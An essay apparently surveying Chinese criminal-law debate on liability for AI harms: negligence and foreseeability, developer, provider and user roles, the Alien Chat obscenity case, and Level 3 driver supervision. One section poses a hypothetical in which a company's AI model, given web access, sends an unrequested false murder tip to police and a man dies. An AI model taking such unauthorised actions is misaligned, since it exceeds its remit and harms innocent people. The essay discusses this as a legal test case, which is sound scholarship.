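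Suppose instead that the engineers studied the records, corrected the software, added a second sensor and repeated the tests without a near miss. The system still fails to detect the tree because of an unusual combination of shape and light. The engineers could foresee that some danger remained, but they had built a reasonable safeguard, so under Zhou's theory they would not be negligent.

### Who decides what was reasonable

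The example suggests that low-degree foresight, unlike general unease about AI, requires some fact about the particular system that makes a certain kind of failure more likely. This distinction works reasonably well when the maker has records. When the maker has gathered none, the court, already knowing how the victim died, must imagine what a proper search would have found.

Wei's main case shows how easily hindsight can affect a judgment of negligence. Wei adapts the 2016 Tesla crash that killed Joshua Brown, imagining a fully self-driving car that kills a pedestrian whose white clothes blend into a bright sky. After the real crash, Tesla collected data from its cars and soon improved the software. Wei infers that better testing would have revealed the fault and that existing technology could have fixed it. The quick repair is good evidence that a solution was available once engineers knew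 what to look for, but weaker evidence that they should have known before the crash. *论智能辅助场景下交通事故的刑事责任*, an article on driver-assistance accidents, argues that a court may use later knowledge to identify the defect but must judge foreseeability by the technology available before the accident.

Zhou also ties reasonableness to the technology of the time, but does not specify in the abstract whose judgement counts. Technical standards are one possible measure. Wei mentions a 2021 government guide to connected vehicles that lists 72 standards, and argues that makers who can prove full compliance have created only a permitted risk. Chen Xuan (2019), in *注意义务的规范本质与判断标准*, gives standards less authority. Chen argues that they help a court infer what care was due, but that the accused's personal ability is decisive. For Chen, a risk is permitted only if the accused followed the rules and was unable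 to avoid the result at the time.

Chen's view fits better with the duty to gather information in Zhou's theory. If compliance were always enough, a company could find a danger that the standards didn't cover and do nothing about it without being criminally liable. But Chen's view gives developers less certainty, since they could meet every published standard and still face prosecution.

### Whether an opaque algorithm is an excuse

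Wei rejects a maker's defence that nobody could foresee the accident because nobody understands how the algorithm reaches its decisions. Wei's first reason is that algorithms are opaque to users but not to makers, whose experts can analyse the code. This is too optimistic about systems built on large neural networks, because engineers can inspect every number in such a network and still not know why it made a particular decision.

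Wei therefore adds that makers should understand what they sell. Chinese ethical norms from 2021 call for AI that people can explain and control, and rules in force since March 2022 require providers of recommendation algorithms to publish the algorithms' basic principles. Wei infers from these a duty to explain how a car will decide. The ethical norms support this only in general terms, and the 2022 rules cover recommendation services, where a mistake is much less likely to kill someone.

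The third and strongest argument concerns foreseeability. Even for an intentional crime, the accused need not have known every step by which the harm would occur, so it would be odd to demand more for negligence. A maker can therefore foresee a crash without being able to foresee the exact calculation that leads to it. Wei warns that otherwise a company could escape punishment more easily the more complex its software was.

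Zhou and Wei agree that a maker need not foresee the precise course of events, and both recognise permitted risk. But Wei holds that makers who breach their duty of care and create an impermissible risk can, for that reason, foresee the harm. On this view, foreseeability does little to limit liability, whereas Zhou treats it as a precondition of the duty.

Zhou and Wei may also differ about a system that its makers cannot explain but have fitted with safeguards, such as a separate program that stops the car whenever an object comes too close. Zhou asks whether the makers controlled the risk reasonably, so the safeguard could be enough. For Wei, selling a car whose decisions its makers cannot explain may itself be a breach, unless the makers can prove they met the relevant standards.

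Zhou and Wei disagree most clearly about innovation. Wei argues that courts may not acquit a maker to encourage technology, because Article 3 requires them to convict when the law defines an act as a crime. Otherwise, any industry could claim that punishment would slow its progress. Zhou can answer that he considers innovation when deciding what counts as negligence, before anyone has been found to meet the definition of a crime. That answers the Article 3 objection, but Zhou would still have to explain why AI developers deserve a standard that other industries may not get.

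### The harm for which nobody is punished

Zhou's limits leave room for a responsibility gap. Chu Chencheng (2018), in *人工智能时代刑法归责的走向*, illustrates the problem with a case discussed by the German scholar Jan Joerden. In thick fog, a driver follows a navigation system's instruction to turn right where there is no bridge, and the car plunges into the Rhine, killing the driver and a passenger. The maker of an ordinary device could have foreseen wrong directions in fog and programmed a warning or a stop. Chu asks what should happen if the device has kept learning and no longer acts under human control.

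Zhou's standard would close part of this gap. The makers of a learning device can foresee that it may give dangerous directions near water, even if they cannot predict when. But if they studied that danger and built in reasonable protection, and the device failed in a way nobody could have prevented, Zhou's theory would leave the deaths unpunished.

There are good reasons to accept that result. Convicting blameless makers would be unfair, and it would achieve little because, as Yang argues, punishment cannot prevent harm that proper care would not have prevented. Chu also favours narrowing negligence so that technology can develop, although Wei's objection about other industries applies here too.

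Victims may still receive compensation. Fang Jianzhong's *用司法为人工智能系牢"安全带"* (2026) describes how the Supreme People's Court's opinions divide civil liability for driver-assistance accidents in proportion to the fault of the driver and the product. This rule may not help victims if neither was at fault, so the case for accepting the gap is stronger where compulsory insurance also covers the loss.

Zhong Ruiyou, the chief prosecutor of Jinhua in Zhejiang province, sounds much less willing to accept it. In *让人工智能在法治轨道上向善而行*, Zhong (2026) argues that technical defects must not become a shield and that the law should break with the idea of "no fault, no liability". But Zhong's proposed rule would apply only to people who failed to take reasonable care, which Zhou would also call fault. Zhong's call for clear rules on presuming fault could make a bigger difference, because makers might then have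 to prove that they had been careful. In an ordinary criminal trial, the prosecution has to prove carelessness.

The size of the gap depends partly on existing offences. Chen Jingchun, one of the scholars in Chen Lei's report, thinks developers can already be criminally liable if serious harm results from their neglect of duties of care and risk control. Pi Yong (2022), in *论自动驾驶汽车生产者的刑事责任*, thinks present offences hardly apply to the makers of self-driving cars. Pi proposes making them responsible for safety throughout production and use, and punishing those who refuse to manage the risks of cars already on the road if the circumstances are serious. Such an offence would cover a company that ignored reports of near misses after its cars went on sale, and prosecutors would not have to prove that the company could have foreseen a particular crash.

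## Dividing responsibility among developers, providers and users

Chinese lawyers commonly sort those involved with an AI product into three roles. A developer designs or trains the system, a provider offers it to others as a product or service, and a user puts it to use. *人工智能应用责任的主体识别与归责设计*, an article on civil liability under a future AI law, adopts these roles and argues that the developer should not be the first party held liable for harm caused by a system in use. One company can hold two roles. For example, a start-up that adapts another firm's language model and sells it as an app is the app's provider and also the developer of part of it.

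### Intent and negligence in each role

| Role | Example of intent | Example of negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds a system for customers to commit fraud with | Skips tests that would have revealed a fault, which later kills someone |
| Provider | Knows that its service produces illegal material and lets this continue | Keeps selling a faulty system despite complaints, and someone is badly injured |
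| User | Uses AI to steal from other people's bank accounts | Follows a system's medical advice without the checks the job requires, and a patient dies |

The bank example comes from Changsha, where a student bought a technique for turning photographs of faces into video that passed a payment app's identity check. Chen Lei reports that the student took more than 50,000 yuan from three people and received a sentence of one year and ten months for theft.

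The examples of negligence all end in death or serious injury because negligence is a crime only where a specific provision makes it one. Zhong describes a Beijing lawyer who in 2025 asked an AI system for similar cases, received two invented ones and cited them to the court. The lawyer had not meant to deceive anyone and was only sternly criticized.

A network service provider can also commit a crime under Article 286-1 of the Criminal Law if it neglects its legal safety duties and refuses to correct this when a regulator orders it to. The crime requires a serious consequence, such as illegal information spreading widely.

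In the abstract of his 2026 article, Zhou places duties on those who design programs and make products, and mentions neither providers nor users. His theory can be extended to them, but only by inference. A provider that adapts a model is designing a program, so it should have to study and control the risks of the part it changes. One that resells a finished system could normally trust the developer's tests until complaints gave it reason to doubt them. Users, who cannot build safeguards into the product, can still keep to its stated limits and stop using it when it behaves dangerously.

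Chen Wei, a professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law whom Chen Lei interviewed, would divide responsibility by how much each party contributed to the harm. Developers come first because they control the algorithm and the training data. Platforms and owners come next, usually for negligence and with lighter sentences. Users who give fixed instructions are fully responsible for the result. If the system goes beyond those instructions, users are responsible only for harm they could foresee, and Chen Wei wants lighter sentences for harm they could not. This is puzzling, because users should not be sentenced at all for harm they are not responsible for.

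The ranking will not fit every case either. A hospital that switches off the safety checks in a medical system may contribute more to a patient's death than the developer who built them. Zhou's focus on who could control the risk would support holding the hospital more responsible.

### Alien Chat: a case of intent

Alien Chat was a companion chatbot app whose AI characters offered young people intimacy and emotional support. Its makers launched it in 2023, using a language model from abroad. By April 2024 it had more than 116,000 users, including 24,000 who paid, and had collected over 3.63 million yuan in fees, according to *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk* (Cao, 2026). That month, after users complained, police arrested two people who had developed and run the app.

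In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai convicted the two defendants of producing obscene material for profit. One received four years in prison and the other 18 months. The court found that they had set the model up to produce such content. *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in a random sample of 12,495 chat segments from 150 paying users, 3,618 (29 per cent) were obscene, involving 141 of the users. The defendants had also skipped a required security assessment, and their review system covered the characters' backgrounds but didn't properly check the conversations.

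On appeal, the defence argued that the changes to the model were meant to make conversations livelier and more emotional. It added that the app was already running when China introduced its interim rules on generative AI in July 2023, and that safety work takes time. It also argued that users had prompted the obscene content, in private chats that did limited social harm. The trial court had already rejected much of this. Cao reports that it found the defendants knew about the rules, and that the model would not have kept producing obscene content without their repeated changes.

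The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court heard the appeal on 14 January 2026 and adjourned it because of the technical questions. According to Zhang, the defence wanted AI experts to testify and experiments to be run to show whether the same set-up would necessarily lead to obscene output. But a set-up can cause obscene output without producing it every time, so comparing the model's output with and without the defendants' changes would have been more useful.

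After a second hearing on 21 May, the court gave its final judgment on 3 December 2026. It upheld both sentences but changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene material for profit. Liu Siwei (2026) learned of the ruling from a defendant's family, as reported in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判*, and a defence lawyer confirmed it to 扬子晚报 for *国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026). Neither report gives the court's reasons.

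The change is surprising because the trial court had accepted that the private chats lacked the features of dissemination. Prosecutors had charged only dissemination, and the trial court had replaced this with production. The unchanged sentences are weak evidence of how serious the appeal judges thought the added conduct was, because producing and disseminating are two forms of the same offence, and Chinese courts may not increase a sentence when only the defendant has appealed.

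The dispute over "producing" is about whether the provider or the user makes the output. A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang, faced the same question in a case that 法治日报 describes in *训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026). Six people had run a service that generated more than 370,000 still images, many of them obscene, for paying users. The defendants pointed out that users chose the characters and typed the instructions. The court replied that users did so within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had substantial control over the output. Their sentences ranged from three years and one month to three years and ten months.

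Users can also be the producers. 中国新闻周刊's *确认了：系淫秽物品！陈某（00后）等7人获刑* (2026) reports that seven people in Jinhua used AI tools to make obscene pictures of comic characters, chose which ones to keep and sold about 130,000 of them. The court gave them suspended sentences of eight months to two years. In both cases, the people convicted had controlled what the system made and earned money from it.

Zhou's theory of negligence has little bearing on the Alien Chat case, since the court found intent. It is more relevant to a provider that never set its model up to produce obscene material but failed to check its output. That provider might breach the duty Zhou describes to build in risk exclusion, but producing obscene material through carelessness is not a crime. If the provider discovered the problem and continued for the fees, prosecutors could argue intent. If it defied a regulator's order, they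 could consider Article 286-1.

Treating the chatbot as a criminal subject would probably have changed little. Liu Xianquan classes today's chatbots as weak AI, so his theory leads to the same two defendants. If the law had also allowed the chatbot to be tried, the court would have had to decide whether it understood that its output was obscene and acted for profit, as the offence requires. The fees went to the business, and nothing suggests that the chatbot wanted them. Its makers would still have been guilty of their part in a joint crime.

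If the chatbot had autonomous awareness, as Wu's category of act-subject requires, the defence could have argued that the chatbot produced the material and the defendants only distributed it. But courts treat an adult who sends a young child to steal as the thief, and by the same reasoning the defendants would still have been producers.

### A driver who does not take over

The law is less settled when a machine drives and a human supervises. Under China's 2021 standard, which Pi uses, cars at Levels 1 and 2 assist a human driver. At Level 3 the system drives, but the person in the driver's seat must be ready to take over. Suppose a Level 3 car fails to recognise roadworks. The person in the seat is looking at a phone and does not react, and the car kills a worker.

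In February 2026, the Supreme People's Court held that drivers using assistance systems remain liable even if they have left the driver's seat, as Caixin reported in *China's Top Court Rules Drivers Are Liable for Cars With Assistance Systems* (2026). The ruling came in a guiding case, meant to give courts nationwide a common standard. ECNS's *China's top court rules drivers liable even with assisted driving activated* (2026) specifies that this responsibility is criminal. But the ruling treats the human as the driver, which is disputed for Level 3 cars.

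Yang Ning would sometimes clear the supervisor, or safety operator, under the principle of trust. Failing to take over is still wrongful, but an operator who reasonably trusts the system to work as designed cannot specifically foresee the accident, and so is not negligent. Whether the trust was reasonable depends on the level of automation, the operator, the system and how the two interact. For example, an operator who has seen the car fail to detect roadworks twice that morning could hardly trust it to detect them the third time.

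Pi rejects this use of the principle because it developed among road users who all have legal duties, and a machine has none. If the law requires people to stay alert in a Level 3 car, it also requires them not to trust the car completely. Pi is still lenient towards the person in the seat, but on the ground that people often cannot do what the law requires. Pi compares taking over a moving car in an emergency to grabbing the reins from a coachman who is about to faint, and would allow people who doubt they can do it to wait until the car has stopped. If they take over and still cannot prevent the crash, Pi would treat it as an event beyond their control.

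Waiting for the car to stop works only if the car detects a problem. In the roadworks example it detects none, so it neither stops nor signals for help.

Pi would place most of the responsibility on the producer, through the proposed offence of refusing to manage the risks of cars already on the road. The producer can control cars after selling them, so it would have to:

- monitor the cars and maintain their software;
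- stop the software from changing itself without approval;
- intervene remotely when monitoring reveals serious danger or someone in the car presses an emergency button.

Huang Chenchen (2020), in *论人工智能缺陷产品生产者的刑事责任*, had already argued that producers' duties after sale include disabling and repairing products remotely. But Huang would excuse producers in some cases, for example if nobody could have detected the defect with current technology or if users ignored a published warning.

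The person with the phone could therefore be acquitted under either Yang Ning's approach or Pi's. Yang Ning asks whether that person's trust was reasonable, while Pi asks whether they were able to prevent the accident. Pi's proposal would also let prosecutors charge a producer that refused to manage a danger, but only under a new law. A producer that monitored its cars carelessly might still escape liability, because managing a danger badly is not the same as refusing to manage it.

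Zhou does not discuss this case in the abstract, but his emphasis on avoidability suggests a starting point. Suppose the first sign of danger appeared two seconds before the crash, and an attentive person would have needed four seconds to regain control. Looking at the phone made no difference, so under Zhou's 2005 test the person would not be negligent. If the danger had been visible for ten seconds, an attentive person could have prevented the death.

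Foreseeability is harder to settle. Yang Ning's operator escapes liability because they could not specifically foresee the accident, but Zhou requires only a low degree of foresight when people use AI. If that standard applies to users as well as makers, an operator who knows that the system sometimes misses obstacles could be negligent even without expecting this particular failure. Zhou also accepts the principle of trust, so he would need to explain when knowing about faults in general makes trust unreasonable.

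The producer's position is clearer. According to ECNS, the Supreme People's Court observed that some drivers stop paying attention once driver assistance is on. Producers can foresee this, so under Zhou's theory a reasonably designed car should probably detect inattention and respond to it. Zhou would then accept some remaining danger as permitted risk. Pi objects that producers receive most of the benefit from such risks while the public suffers most of the harm. Pi would also forbid producers from programming a car to save its passengers by steering into pedestrians.

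If the maker and the driver are both at fault, existing offences may treat them unequally. A driver who kills one person normally commits the traffic offence only if they bear full or main responsibility for the accident. The general offence of negligently causing death, which could apply to the maker, has no such threshold. *论智能辅助场景下交通事故的刑事责任* therefore proposes using the traffic offence's thresholds to narrow the liability of makers and AI service providers.

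### A false tip that nobody ordered

Suppose a company tests its own AI model and gives it access to real websites. Nobody tells the model to contact the police, but it sends a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website.

This invented case is a good test of Zhou's premise that AI cannot operate without people. The premise holds here, because people trained the model, ran it and gave it access to real websites. But no person decided to send the tip. The premise means there is human conduct to investigate, but it doesn't follow that anybody deserves blame.

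Suppose the police believe the tip, and an innocent man dies while running from them. Under Zhou's theory, the people in charge could probably be held responsible even if they had not foreseen a false murder tip, because earlier tests had shown models submitting forms on real websites. They could also have prevented the death by keeping the model offline. Without any earlier warning, the death might go unpunished under Zhou's theory.

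The company in this example is both developer and user, so there is no outside customer to blame. A prosecutor would still have to work out which employees knew about the danger and could have acted on it.

Under Liu Xianquan's theory, one unexpected action would not make the model a strong AI. Such an action fits better in Zhong's category of harm that AI causes by itself, when no human has given a clearly illegal instruction. Zhong's example, Alien Chat, is an odd one because the court found that people had set the model up to act as it did.

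### The Supreme People's Court and the scholars

The Supreme People's Court's September 2026 opinion on AI disputes deals mainly with civil liability. Jiang Peishan (2026), in *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任*, explains that under Article 3 a party normally pays damages only if it was at fault, unless a statute presumes fault or makes fault unnecessary. Under Article 7, courts should be cautious about holding providers of generative AI liable. The drafters compared these providers to internet platforms, which must act once they receive a valid complaint. But the court's adjudication committee insisted that companies cannot profit without also taking responsibility. A provider that ignores an obvious infringement may have to pay damages together with the user.

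The drafters added Article 20, which covers crime, after the committee asked for a firmer stance on people who use AI to commit offences. One of its examples is a driver who fits a device to defeat the monitoring in an assisted-driving system and then causes an accident. That driver deliberately disabled a safeguard, so the example offers little help where a developer, a provider and a user have each been slightly careless.

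Article 17 may matter more in practice. It directs courts to make full use of appraisers, expert assistants and technical investigators when a case raises specialist questions about AI. The opinion mainly concerns civil matters, but the Alien Chat appeal shows that criminal courts need the same help.

The scholars in Chen Lei's report, which followed a June 2026 conference at Beijing Normal University, also keep responsibility with humans. Wang Zhixiang, a professor at the university, says AI cannot form free will and so cannot bear criminal responsibility. Chen Wei thinks AI systems are more than an extension of their users, but people and organisations must still answer for them.

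Chen Wei would make algorithm registration and safety assessments compulsory, and reserve criminal law for serious breaches that cause grave harm. This would give developers and providers clearer instructions than Zhou's general duty to control risk. But as with technical standards, a company could complete every assessment and still learn of a new danger from its customers.
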